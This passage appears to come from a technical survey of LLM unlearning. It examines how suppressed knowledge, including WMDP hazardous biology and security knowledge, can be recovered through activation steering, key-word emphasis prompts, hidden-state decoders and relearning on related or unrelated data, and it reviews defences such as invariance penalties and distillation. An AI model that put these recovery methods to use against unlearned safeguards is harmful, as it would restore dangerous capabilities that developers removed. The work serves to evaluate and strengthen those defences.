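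A more convincing test of suppression is to restore answers using a signal that cannot contain them. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They translated TOFU from English into four languages, fine-tuned the models on it, and used DPO to make them refuse questions about 1% of the authors in the dataset.

They then unlearned a different group of authors from a copy of the fine-tuned model and recorded how this shifted the activations in each layer. The resulting direction $g$ describes what unlearning does in general, without using any question about the authors under test. They subtracted it from the first unlearned model's hidden state $h$ in three consecutive layers:

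$$h' = h - \alpha \|h\|\, g,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random directions of the same size helped much less. Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength on the forgotten questions themselves, so the figures are closer to a best case for an attacker than to a typical result. But $g$ could not have supplied an author's birthplace, which makes this stronger evidence of residual knowledge than patching. They found the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO, so it was not just a matter of switching off a refusal.

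The comparison of hidden states is less decisive. For the same question, the hidden states of the fine-tuned and unlearned models pointed in nearly the same direction in the early and middle layers, then diverged in the later ones. But this measure is not very sensitive, since even unrelated questions produce hidden states with similar directions. Another analysis of the same hidden states clearly separated the two models by layer 10 for Chinese questions.

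Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, left the unlearned model unchanged and trained a new decoder on the hidden states of each layer. They trained it on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In one example from MUSE-News, an NPO model gave the year of a party as 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. The decoders recovered substantial information on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, including from models unlearned with RMU, which had resisted the simple classifiers used by Li and colleagues.

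Each of these decoders is large, with about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B, and training one on forget-set answers is a limited form of relearning. Training the same decoder on a retrained reference model would show how many answers the decoder learns to guess.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model can encode a fact without any effect on its output. This happens when the fact is encoded along a direction in the hidden state that adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the output probabilities unchanged. The proof does not establish their broader claim that most suppression comes from an output matrix that has become insensitive to the sensitive information. Hong and colleagues found that unlearning barely changed this matrix (its cosine similarity with the original was above 0.999). If the same is true of the newer models, training probably moved the information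 into directions to which the matrix was already insensitive.

### Emphasizing the key words

In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) recovered answers by changing only the question. This group, which is separate from those behind NPO and the rounding tests, tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on BBC news, the Harry Potter books and the biology part of WMDP. Four of their six methods were also in the rounding tests: gradient ascent and NPO, each in one version with a retain loss and another with a penalty. The other two were RMU and the task-vector method, which overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original.

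To find the words that matter, they removed one token $x_i$ at a time from the question $x$ and measured the effect on the answer $y$:

$$C(x_i, y) = \text{LP}(x, y) - \text{LP}(x \setminus x_i,\, y),$$

where LP is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Tokens with the largest positive contributions count as key words. For a question about a pay rise for health workers in Scotland, these included "rise" and "Scotland" before unlearning. Afterwards, the model no longer relied on them and answered 7% instead of 6.5%.

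To recover a lost answer, Zhang and colleagues appended an instruction to focus on the question word and some of the original key words, such as "How" and "Northern". They tried different subsets of the key words and always used greedy decoding. The table gives averages over the six methods, in percent. The first two columns show how often the key words stayed similar after unlearning, for answers the model kept and answers it lost. The other two show how many lost answers came back through repeated sampling and through emphasis.

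| Benchmark | Similar key words, answer kept | Similar key words, answer lost | Recovered by sampling | Recovered by emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 69.6 | 35.4 | 33.8 | 51.2 |
| Books | 49.6 | 28.2 | 15.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP | 24.3 | 18.0 | 31.3 | 54.4 |

The averages combine very different results. On news, emphasis recovered 83.3% of lost answers after the task-vector method but only 9.5% after RMU. Some of these figures may be based on very few questions, since two out of 21 would give 9.5%. The six published news rates average 50.3%, slightly below the stated 51.2%.

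The recovery rates show that some answers were still easy to elicit without changing the weights. They probably overstate how many, because the method makes several attempts at each question, and four key words alone have 15 possible subsets. On WMDP's multiple-choice questions, a model that changes its answer at random will soon reach the right one. Running the same search on MUSE's retrained reference models would show how much luck contributes to the recovery rates on news and books.

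The explanation that unlearning works by disrupting focus is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues inferred focus by removing words, without measuring attention inside the model. When the model answered wrongly, they looked for the words that supported its wrong answer, and a different answer may naturally depend on different words. On WMDP, the key words stayed similar for only 24.3% of the answers the model kept, so it often answered correctly while relying on other words. The finding still fits the change in attention weights that Yang and colleagues observed, and it may help explain why a fact can disappear from one prompt format and survive in another.

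### Short runs and internal change

Hong and colleagues patched models only after unlearning had finished, and their runs were not obviously short. Their table lists 6,000 passages per concept, although the text could mean 6,000 across all ten concepts. At 32 passages per update, 6,000 passages would take 188 updates per epoch, compared with 13 for the largest standard TOFU forget set. Their results therefore show which components a typical run changes, but not whether a short run acts on coefficients because it is short or whether a longer run would eventually rewrite the value vectors.

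Hong and colleagues tracked the side effects of unlearning from epoch to epoch, using DPO, gradient difference and two versions of NPO. They compared the model's answers with those it gave before unlearning, and the match fell at the same time for questions about the target concept and questions about unrelated ones. They attribute this to the last layers' coefficients, which affect output on every subject. Shared weights elsewhere in the model could have the same effect. A lower match also does not always mean lost knowledge, because the model may give the same fact in different words.

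Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of training length by saving the model after every 20% of a run slightly longer than usual. At each checkpoint, they measured the recovery rate and the share of irrelevant or nonsensical answers. With NPO and the penalty, recovery fell and damage rose as training continued, and intermediate checkpoints offered a partial compromise. With RMU, the model was damaged less, but the recovery rate was hard to reduce further. More training can thus make answers harder to recover, but the recovery rate also falls when the model writes nonsense. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether reliance on key words changed between checkpoints.

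How accuracy changes during a run also depends on the method. *RippleBench* (2025) tested eight successive checkpoints of an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Accuracy fell steadily under RMU, while under gradient difference some intermediate checkpoints scored higher than later ones. Under a method called ELM, accuracy near the target dropped sharply and then partly recovered. These scores are based on the model's answers, so they do not show which components changed at each stage.

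The closest evidence on small weight changes comes from Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*. They blended the weights of the original model $\theta_0$ and the unlearned model $\theta_u$ in different proportions:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

A small $t$ gives a model that has moved only part of the way. Verbatim recall weakened first, and "deeper forgetting" came later. This suggests that a run that moves the weights too little may stop a model from reciting a text without removing much of the knowledge in it. But training did not follow a straight line between the two sets of weights, so a real checkpoint from halfway through the run could behave differently.

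Patching successive checkpoints of a single run would show whether value vectors account for a larger share of the effect as training continues, but none of these studies did this. Layer-by-layer comparisons like those in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* could also track the change over time. That paper treats small shifts in hidden states as reversible and large, sustained ones as irreversible.

There is better evidence that the objective affects where unlearning acts. Yang and colleagues stopped every run once forget-set performance reached a fixed threshold, such as 33% on questions with three options, and used the lowest learning rate that could reach it. Ordinary gradient difference reduced promoting influence only in the last layers. When they added a penalty on new suppression, promoting influence fell in all layers. The penalty may also have changed the number of updates needed, so the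 comparison does not hold the training budget fixed. But both methods reached the same target level of forgetting in the model's answers through different changes inside the model.

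## Retraining on related facts: how much comes back

Retraining can reveal knowledge that prompting and patching miss, but training on the forgotten facts may teach them again. For example, a model retrained on 100 unlearned birthdays would soon answer every question correctly, even if it had kept none of the birthdays after unlearning.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, a 2024 study of relearning, used relearning data that gives no direct information about the test questions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) sets out the general principle that an evaluation should add as little new information to the model as possible. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) based their test on facts that reveal almost nothing about one another.

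### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had the true year been 1949, the unlearned weights would then have been no different, apart from the randomness of training.

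Nobody can directly check how much knowledge remains after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They unlearn a set of facts, split the set at random into two parts, retrain the model on one part (T) and test it on the other (V). If the facts are independent, training on T cannot teach the model the facts in V. But if unlearning suppressed all the facts in the same way, undoing the suppression for T should also undo it for V.

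They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | A broad exam, regrouped into categories with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and computer security | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

WMDP-Deduped contains only 785 of the about 3,260 WMDP questions, because Deeb and Roger removed those that tested a skill or resembled another question. They retrained on 628 questions from each dataset and tested on 157.

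The experiments used gradient difference, RMU, or training on wrong answers to unlearn the facts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions with four options. For the main results, the strength of each method was set so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

### Recovery rates and guessing

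The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on V, unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on V, original model after retraining}}.$$

For the three pretrained datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues released. Retraining the original model too is a useful control, because practice with the question format may raise any model's score.

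The recovery rate includes correct guesses, however. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6% after retraining. A model that guesses among four options would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both models' scores to account for guessing lowers the recovery rate from 88% to 81%.

On the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, though it remained high after RMU. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2%, so the low rates don't mean that a third of the birthdays survived the first two methods. If the original model still answered nearly every question correctly, a rate below 35% is close to what the never-taught model would get. The 31.2% may be partly luck,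 since it is the best result from several learning rates and epochs.

The low recovery could also mean that the test cannot detect hidden birthdays. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model that was almost certain to retain them. They trained only the first half of its layers until it got 98% of the birthdays right, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and stayed at 82% on others. Retraining raised the 35% to 83%. The unlearning had taken 11 epochs, and Deeb and Roger's standard retraining lasts at most six. So the test can detect hidden birthdays, although it might miss facts hidden separately in different parts of the network.

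Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach facts by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more successful than it would be on pretrained knowledge. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one dataset, and the rounding experiments did recover long passages that models had learned by fine-tuning. The birthday result also depends on how the dataset was made. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer's question, Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, which reversed the result for gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

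### Stronger unlearning on the same facts

Deeb and Roger reduced the weight of the retain loss in RMU on the Years dataset to test whether this loss had protected the target facts by holding the model too close to its original state. As unlearning became stronger, accuracy fell first on the forget set, then on the retain set. Retraining restored high accuracy on the unlearned dates even when accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, the guessing level. Retraining often worked even on models unlearned with no retain loss.

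The retain loss therefore does not explain most of the recovery. The results are consistent with the forget loss changing the model's answers while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. But Deeb and Roger varied the balance between the two losses, not the number of updates, so this experiment cannot show what a longer run would remove.

### Stored facts or general ability

A capable model might do well on V without having stored the facts. Retraining could restore its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and the model could then rule out wrong options. One MMLU question asks about the resistance of a coil in an electrical meter and offers "low", "very low", "high" and "almost zero". A model could choose "high", the correct answer, just because the other three are similar.

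The Years questions are harder to answer by inference from related knowledge. For example, one question is when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, and the options are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. Knowing roughly when he reigned would not be enough to pick out 1975. Recovery on Years is therefore better evidence of stored facts than recovery on MMLU.

The never-taught control is direct evidence against the objection for the birthdays, because general ability and retraining together brought that model only about six points above guessing. The pretrained datasets have no such control, since nobody has trained a Llama 3 model without these facts, so the case that those facts were stored depends on how hard the questions are to guess.

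When researchers retrain an unlearned model on the target facts themselves, they can compare how fast it learns them with how fast the retrained reference does. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had unlearned part of TOFU with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training rapidly regained their ROUGE scores. The paper's method, DareU, resisted relearning better than these, but less well than the retrained reference. These results support residual knowledge, but the comparison measures each model's gain from its own starting score, and a model whose score has fallen to nearly zero can gain a lot just by relearning the style of TOFU's answers.

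*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) controls for unequal starting points by comparing checkpoints with almost the same forget accuracy and similar damage to general text prediction. It applies Deeb and Roger's test to both. Adding the paper's method to an existing one still reduced recovery, so the starting score does not explain the difference in this comparison.

A model's failure to relearn knowledge doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed either. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, retraining with one optimizer recovered nothing in any model, and retraining with another damaged the general abilities of all of them, so neither setting could be used to distinguish robust models from fragile ones.

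*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* retrained 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WMDP. Retraining raised accuracy by 27 percentage points after unlearning with RMU and by 30 after unlearning with its adaptive variant. Models with large internal changes on general text recovered little because their general behavior had already collapsed.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

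*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (ICML 2026) classifies forgetting partly by how much performance relearning restores. Forgetting is reversible if relearning brings performance on the forget set almost back to its original level, and irreversible if a large loss remains. A separate label, catastrophic, applies when performance on the retain set collapses too. The goal is irreversible forgetting that preserves performance on the retain set.

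The paper measures internal change by running the same texts through the model before and after unlearning. It compares the main directions along which activations vary, how far the average activation has moved, and whether texts that produced similar activations still do. It also estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. The summary measure is the average movement over all $L$ layers:

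$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|p_i^{\text{after}} - p_i^{\text{before}}\|.$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of layer $i$'s average activation on the plane formed by the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most.

The main experiments trained Yi-6B, a six-billion-weight model, to forget arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. After a single removal request, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate. The model changed little internally, and retraining it for one pass over the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy.

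Other runs processed removal requests one after another, each starting from the model left by the previous one. The table shows percent accuracy on the forget set for gradient ascent.

| Learning rate | Requests | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | $D$ after unlearning | $D$ after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 100 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
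| 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 133.2 | 104.6 |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 36.3 | 70.5 | – | – |

With 100 requests, raising the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.00003 made the forgetting irreversible. At the higher rate, increasing the number of requests from 6 to 100 had the same effect. Accuracy after unlearning was a poor guide to whether the forgetting would last, because 9.1% and 0.0% both look severe. Internal movement was a better guide, as it was over ten times as large in the model that did not recover.

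That model had not removed the target selectively, since its accuracy on the retain set also fell to zero. Relearning raised retain accuracy only to 1.8%. NPO did less damage at the same learning rate and number of requests, but relearning still raised accuracy on the forget set only from 37.8% to 57.0%.

The model with 6 requests also had much less relearning than the model with 100, because relearning used as much data as the requests had covered. Its incomplete recovery, to 70.5%, might therefore reflect a short relearning run more than lasting removal. Giving both models the same amount of relearning would test this.

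### What unrelated text can bring back

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* also varied the source and amount of relearning data. The next table shows results for a Yi-6B model whose forget accuracy had dropped to 0% after 100 unlearning requests. Each row gives the size of the relearning set relative to the forget set and the forget accuracy after relearning, in percent.

| Relearning data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
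|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Retraining on a tenth of the forget set produced most of the recovery, so relearning took far less data than unlearning had. Retraining on text from outside the forget set produced slower recovery, but that text could not have taught the model the particular abstracts and programs.

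The objection that recovered accuracy reflects general ability is much stronger for this experiment than for Deeb and Roger's experiment. The accuracy score is presumably the share of next tokens predicted correctly. A model that had never trained on these documents would still predict many of their tokens from its knowledge of English and programming. A model at 0% has lost those general skills, and training on unrelated text may have restored them. A retrained reference would show how much of the 65.7% requires memory of the documents, but the paper does not include one.

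Relearning on the forget set can also teach the model more than it originally knew. In one NPO run, accuracy reached 83.8% after relearning, above the original 78.9%. The paper suggests that unlearning may help the model form better representations. A simpler explanation is that any model improves on texts when it trains on them again. Giving the original model the same extra training, as Deeb and Roger did, would distinguish between these explanations.

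Internal movement ($D$) also has limits as a predictor of recovery. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, a gradient ascent run with $D = 2.56$ recovered to 77.2% after relearning, while an NPO run with $D = 1.26$ recovered only to 43.6%. The run with less movement had the more lasting loss, so the measure is safest for comparing runs of the same method on the same model.

The paper did find a case of forgetting that it calls seemingly irreversible and non-catastrophic. The method combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which restricts updates to the most influential weights. After 50 requests, forget accuracy had fallen from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But retain accuracy had also fallen by 14 points, a considerable loss. The relearning data excluded the forget set, although a tenth of that set had been enough to restore performance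 in the main experiments. The forgetting might therefore not survive a stronger test.

### Keeping forgetting stable under ordinary fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model for other tasks after unlearning, and this can reverse the forgetting even if nobody is trying to recover the target knowledge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*. They unlearned hazardous biology with RMU or NPO, then fine-tuned separate copies on six tasks, including school mathematics, news classification and sentiment analysis.

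Forget quality here is one minus accuracy on the biology questions, so a model that guesses among four options scores 0.75. It is unrelated to TOFU's statistical test of the same name. The last column averages forget quality over three points in the later fine-tuning and over all six tasks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 |
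| RMU with invariance | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| NPO with invariance | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Fine-tuning on six tasks, none of them about biology, reversed more than four-fifths of RMU's effect. The original model's score barely moved under the same fine-tuning, so it was not learning biology from the new tasks. This is strong evidence that RMU had left much of the knowledge in place. NPO had removed less to begin with but kept more of its effect.

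Invariant unlearning, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to the usual unlearning loss $\ell_u$:

$$\ell_u(\theta) + \lambda \left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell(w \circ \theta;\, D)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}.$$

The second loss, $\ell$, measures performance on an ordinary fine-tuning task $D$, and $w$ is a number that scales the model's output. The penalty is zero when a slight change in $w$ would neither help nor hurt performance on that task. This is meant to make later fine-tuning less likely to undo the unlearning. But the penalty only accounts for changes in the output's scale, while fine-tuning can change billions of weights, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the unlearning will last.

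Using only school mathematics for $D$ also protected the model during the other five tasks. Adding more tasks to the penalty did not help further. Using the forget set worked less well, plausibly because the penalty then pulls the model toward doing well on the texts it is supposed to forget.

The direction of the weight changes may explain the improvement. After NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the weight changes from unlearning, with a cosine similarity of −0.41 between the two sets of changes. With the invariance penalty, the two were nearly orthogonal, with a similarity of 0.09.

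Wang and colleagues also retrained directly on the biology texts, using 60 examples from the forget set for one epoch. Forget quality after RMU fell from 0.68 to 0.36, the original model's level. The RMU run had used 800 text samples, more than 13 times as many. There was no control model that had never been taught the material, but 60 examples are unlikely to teach the full range of biology in the test. With the invariance penalty, forget quality fell only to 0.54. It fell even less, from 0.66 to 0.60, with sharpness-aware training, which seeks weights where small changes have little effect on the forget loss.

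On the news half of MUSE, fine-tuning a model unlearned with NPO on commonsense language puzzles raised its recitation score from 2.53 to 57.27, close to its 58.40 before unlearning. When invariance was added to NPO, the score stayed at zero, which is lower than a retrained reference model would score. Factual answers were harder to suppress: on questions about the forgotten articles, the model with invariance still scored 48.68 after the same fine-tuning, compared with 64.96 for NPO alone.

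The added stability requires more computing time. On an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, ordinary NPO took 15 minutes and had an average forget quality of 0.61 during later fine-tuning, while the invariant version took 118 minutes and averaged 0.70. TAR, a method that simulates later fine-tuning during unlearning, also reached 0.70 but took about 7,440 minutes.

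## Longer and costlier runs: whether more training removes the remainder

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* includes an unusually direct test of whether short unlearning runs leave knowledge behind because they stop too early. One run lasted as long as the model's pretraining, and it made the model's outputs almost identical to those of a model that had never learned the target knowledge. But when both models were then trained on that knowledge, the unlearned model learned it much faster.

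### As many updates as pretraining

The test used a 300-million-weight model that had learned all four arithmetic operations and a reference model that had learned only addition and subtraction. The goal was to remove multiplication and division, on which the first model scored about 87%. The researchers trained the first model to match the reference model's next-token probabilities on the whole training mixture, including the multiplication and division problems. The run took 1,000 updates, as many as pretraining, with the same batch size and a similar average learning rate. A developer could not normally do this, because it requires a model already retrained without multiplication and division.

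The difference between the two models' outputs fell almost to zero. The researchers then trained both models on multiplication and division for 500 updates, trying ten learning rates and recording the best recovery at each point. The matched model relearned much faster than the reference. The result was the same for a smaller model trained on English and Korean, with Korean as the target.

This remainder can't be due to too few updates, or to updates that were too small. The objective explains it better. For each prediction, the run minimizes

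$$\sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)},$$

where $q(v)$ is the reference's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ is the probability from the model in training. The slope of this loss with respect to the logit of $v$ is $p(v) - q(v)$, which is zero once the two models agree. From then on, further updates hardly change the weights. Weights that could still support multiplication can survive as long as they have no effect on the output.

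The difference in relearning speed came from the starting weights. When the researchers trained a randomly initialized model on the same probabilities, it relearned multiplication and division about as slowly as the reference.

### Distilling an unlearned model

In distillation, a student model is trained to match a teacher model's output probabilities. The paper's practical method uses an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher in place of the unavailable reference. The researchers first unlearned the target in 10 to 500 updates, using gradient difference, RMU or a loss that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set toward a uniform distribution. They then trained a randomly initialized student of the same size to match the teacher's probabilities on the pretraining text.

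The Korean experiment shows why the student does not inherit the knowledge. Unlearning with the uniform-prediction loss raised the teacher's loss on Korean text from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss of about 12.45 for a model that gives equal probability to every token in its vocabulary of roughly 256,000. During distillation, the student is therefore trained on Korean text to match nearly uniform predictions, and its loss does not use the actual next token. The teacher's weights may still encode Korean, but the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities.

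Any knowledge that still shows in the teacher's outputs can pass to the student. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the uniform-prediction teacher, and its student was less resistant to relearning. This would be a bigger problem for individual facts than for a whole language. A teacher might fail questions about people but still complete their biographies, as the GPT-2 models did. It would then teach those biographies to its student if they appeared in the distillation text.

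### What resistance to relearning costs

A fresh student needs about as much training as the original model did. To reduce this cost, the researchers start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new model, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives a little noise. Distillation then runs until the copy regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained abilities or has been trained on the whole pretraining text once. The paper calls this method UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs".

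More damage made the target harder to relearn but required a longer repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For arithmetic, resistance improved meaningfully only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the repair used around 35% of the pretraining text for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. The amount of noise mattered less than $\alpha$, and simply shrinking the weights could also work.

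At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. That figure is based on training updates alone and omits the compute for running the teacher on the same text during distillation. If ordinary training takes about $6ND$ operations, the teacher adds about $2ND$, which would raise UNDO's total to between 80% and 107% of the compute for retraining. UNDO saves more on labeling, since it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

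The method was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion weights. The researchers did not have the original pretraining text and distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion that Google used. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after repair.

| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
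| 0.6 | 25 |

At $\alpha = 0.6$, accuracy was no better than guessing among four options, so the main experiments used 0.25. This slowed relearning of hazardous biology and computer security, but other robust methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. The paper attributes the weaker result to too little distillation. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining text as the small models did at $\alpha = 0.6$, distillation would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as the researchers used.

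### More passes over less text

In most unlearning work, a longer run means more passes over the forget set. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how far extra passes can make up for a smaller forget set. They used RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a task usually run for one epoch. Training on a random 5% of the forget set lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions almost as much as training on the full set, but only with more than one epoch. A random 1% needed over 70 epochs. General knowledge scores stayed about the same as with the full set.

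A coreset is a subset that can replace a whole dataset in training. Pal and colleagues found the same effect with NPO and on MUSE, and they did not need more elaborate ways of choosing the subset.

Seventy epochs over 1% of the texts amount to 0.7 of an epoch over all of them. If the batch size was the same, the 70-epoch run made fewer updates than the standard one. The experiment suggests that RMU needs a certain number of updates and that the choice of hazardous texts matters little. It doesn't show that making more updates than usual removes more knowledge.

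The coreset effect also makes it less likely that RMU removes individual facts. Training on only 5% of the articles lowers test scores about as much as training on all of them, even though it cannot directly target facts found only in the other 95%. This is easier to explain if RMU suppresses the whole subject. Pal and colleagues' finding that keywords from the forget set account for much of the effect fits that interpretation. Models unlearned with the small subsets resisted jailbreaks about as well as the others but may have been more vulnerable to relearning.

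### Deliberate collapse on the forget questions

Longer training clearly helped in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to collapse, losing variety until it gives only a few answers. Scholten and colleagues cause this collapse deliberately, but only on forget questions, the ones the model should stop answering correctly. In each round, the model generates several answers to a forget question. The method then trains the model on the answer that overlaps least with its original one, along with ordinary examples from the retain set.

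A simple calculation shows how this develops over time. Suppose the model can give only two answers, and the one to forget has probability $p_0$. With $n$ samples, the method selects the forgotten answer only if all $n$ contain it. If each round trained the model to match the selected answers exactly, the probability after $t$ rounds would be

$$p_t = p_0^{\,n^t}.$$

With five samples and a starting probability of 0.99, the answer's probability falls slowly at first and then quickly, to 0.95, 0.78, 0.28 and 0.002 in successive rounds. Raising the starting probability to 0.999 delays this fall by only one or two rounds, whereas in the earlier two-token model it makes gradient ascent take about ten times as long. Real updates make only part of this change in each round, so the probability falls more slowly in practice.

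The experiments removed 20 of the authors in TOFU. On Phi-1.5, three methods (DPO, NPO and SimNPO) stopped improving after about 10 epochs. The collapse method was still improving at 20 epochs, or about 260 updates, with little effect on utility.

The timing of the collapse depended on the model. One run on a Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters converged within 50 updates, or two epochs. Phi-1.5 needed at least 10 samples per question to collapse fully, and with 10 it did so only in the eighth epoch. With fewer samples, it converged on answers that still partly overlapped with the originals.

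Utility dropped when the model collapsed, then recovered quickly. A run that ended in the epoch of the collapse would have left the model at its lowest utility, and a developer who saw the drop might have abandoned a method that was about to work.

Repeated sampling recovered very little from the collapsed models. Scholten and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from the collapsed Llama model, and these shared almost no words with the correct answers. This was still true when they made each answer begin with "The answer is:", a prompt that exposed much of the knowledge left in a refusal-trained model. But the score measures only word overlap, so it counts an empty answer as perfect forgetting, and Llama models often collapsed to giving empty answers.

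Scholten and colleagues did not test relearning, so it is uncertain how much knowledge the long runs removed. The arithmetic experiment showed that a model can keep an ability even when its outputs on the target are ideal. Still, the collapse method is fast enough to try. Twenty epochs took about 40 minutes for Phi-1.5 on one high-end GPU, and 10 epochs took about 200 minutes for a 12-billion-weight Gemma model.

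### Approaching the retrained model in image classification

In image classification, better training targets can bring an unlearned model close to a retrained one with much less computation. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, deleted part of one class from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They trained a small teacher network only on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones, then used its probabilities as labels for the deleted images. The unlearned model's predictions came substantially closer to the retrained model's, especially for images similar to the deleted ones.

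Training longer on worse targets can leave the model further from the retrained model than a short run would. Dolgova and Stich proved for logistic regression that training to convergence on random labels, which pull predictions towards 0.5, brings the model's average logit to zero. Developers usually stop such runs after a few epochs, which limits the drift.

This result may not carry over to language models. When only part of a class is deleted, a retrained classifier can still learn what the class looks like from the remaining images, so it would probably recognize many of the deleted ones. Matching its predictions therefore requires little change to the original model. By contrast, a language model retrained without an invented author's biography could not learn that author's birthplace from the other biographies. A classifier also makes one prediction per image, while a language model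 can express the same fact in response to many different prompts. Finally, closeness to retraining was measured here by similarity of predictions, which the arithmetic model also achieved without losing the underlying ability.

### What stops an ordinary run from continuing

According to Pal and colleagues, the usual reason for choosing few epochs is that longer training risks collapse and lost utility. Under gradient ascent, the useful period can be as short as six updates, the point at which forget quality peaked on TOFU's smallest forget set.

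With NPO, the limit is its fading updates. In the earlier calculation with $b = 0.1$, once a text's log-probability has fallen a long way, each doubling of the run lowers it by only about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{b} \approx 6.9.$$

If this is spread evenly over a 20-token answer, each token's probability falls by about 30%. Lowering every token's probability from 8% to 0.1% would take a run roughly 6,000 times as long. A higher learning rate or a smaller $b$ would help more than extra epochs, but either would bring back some of the risk of collapse.

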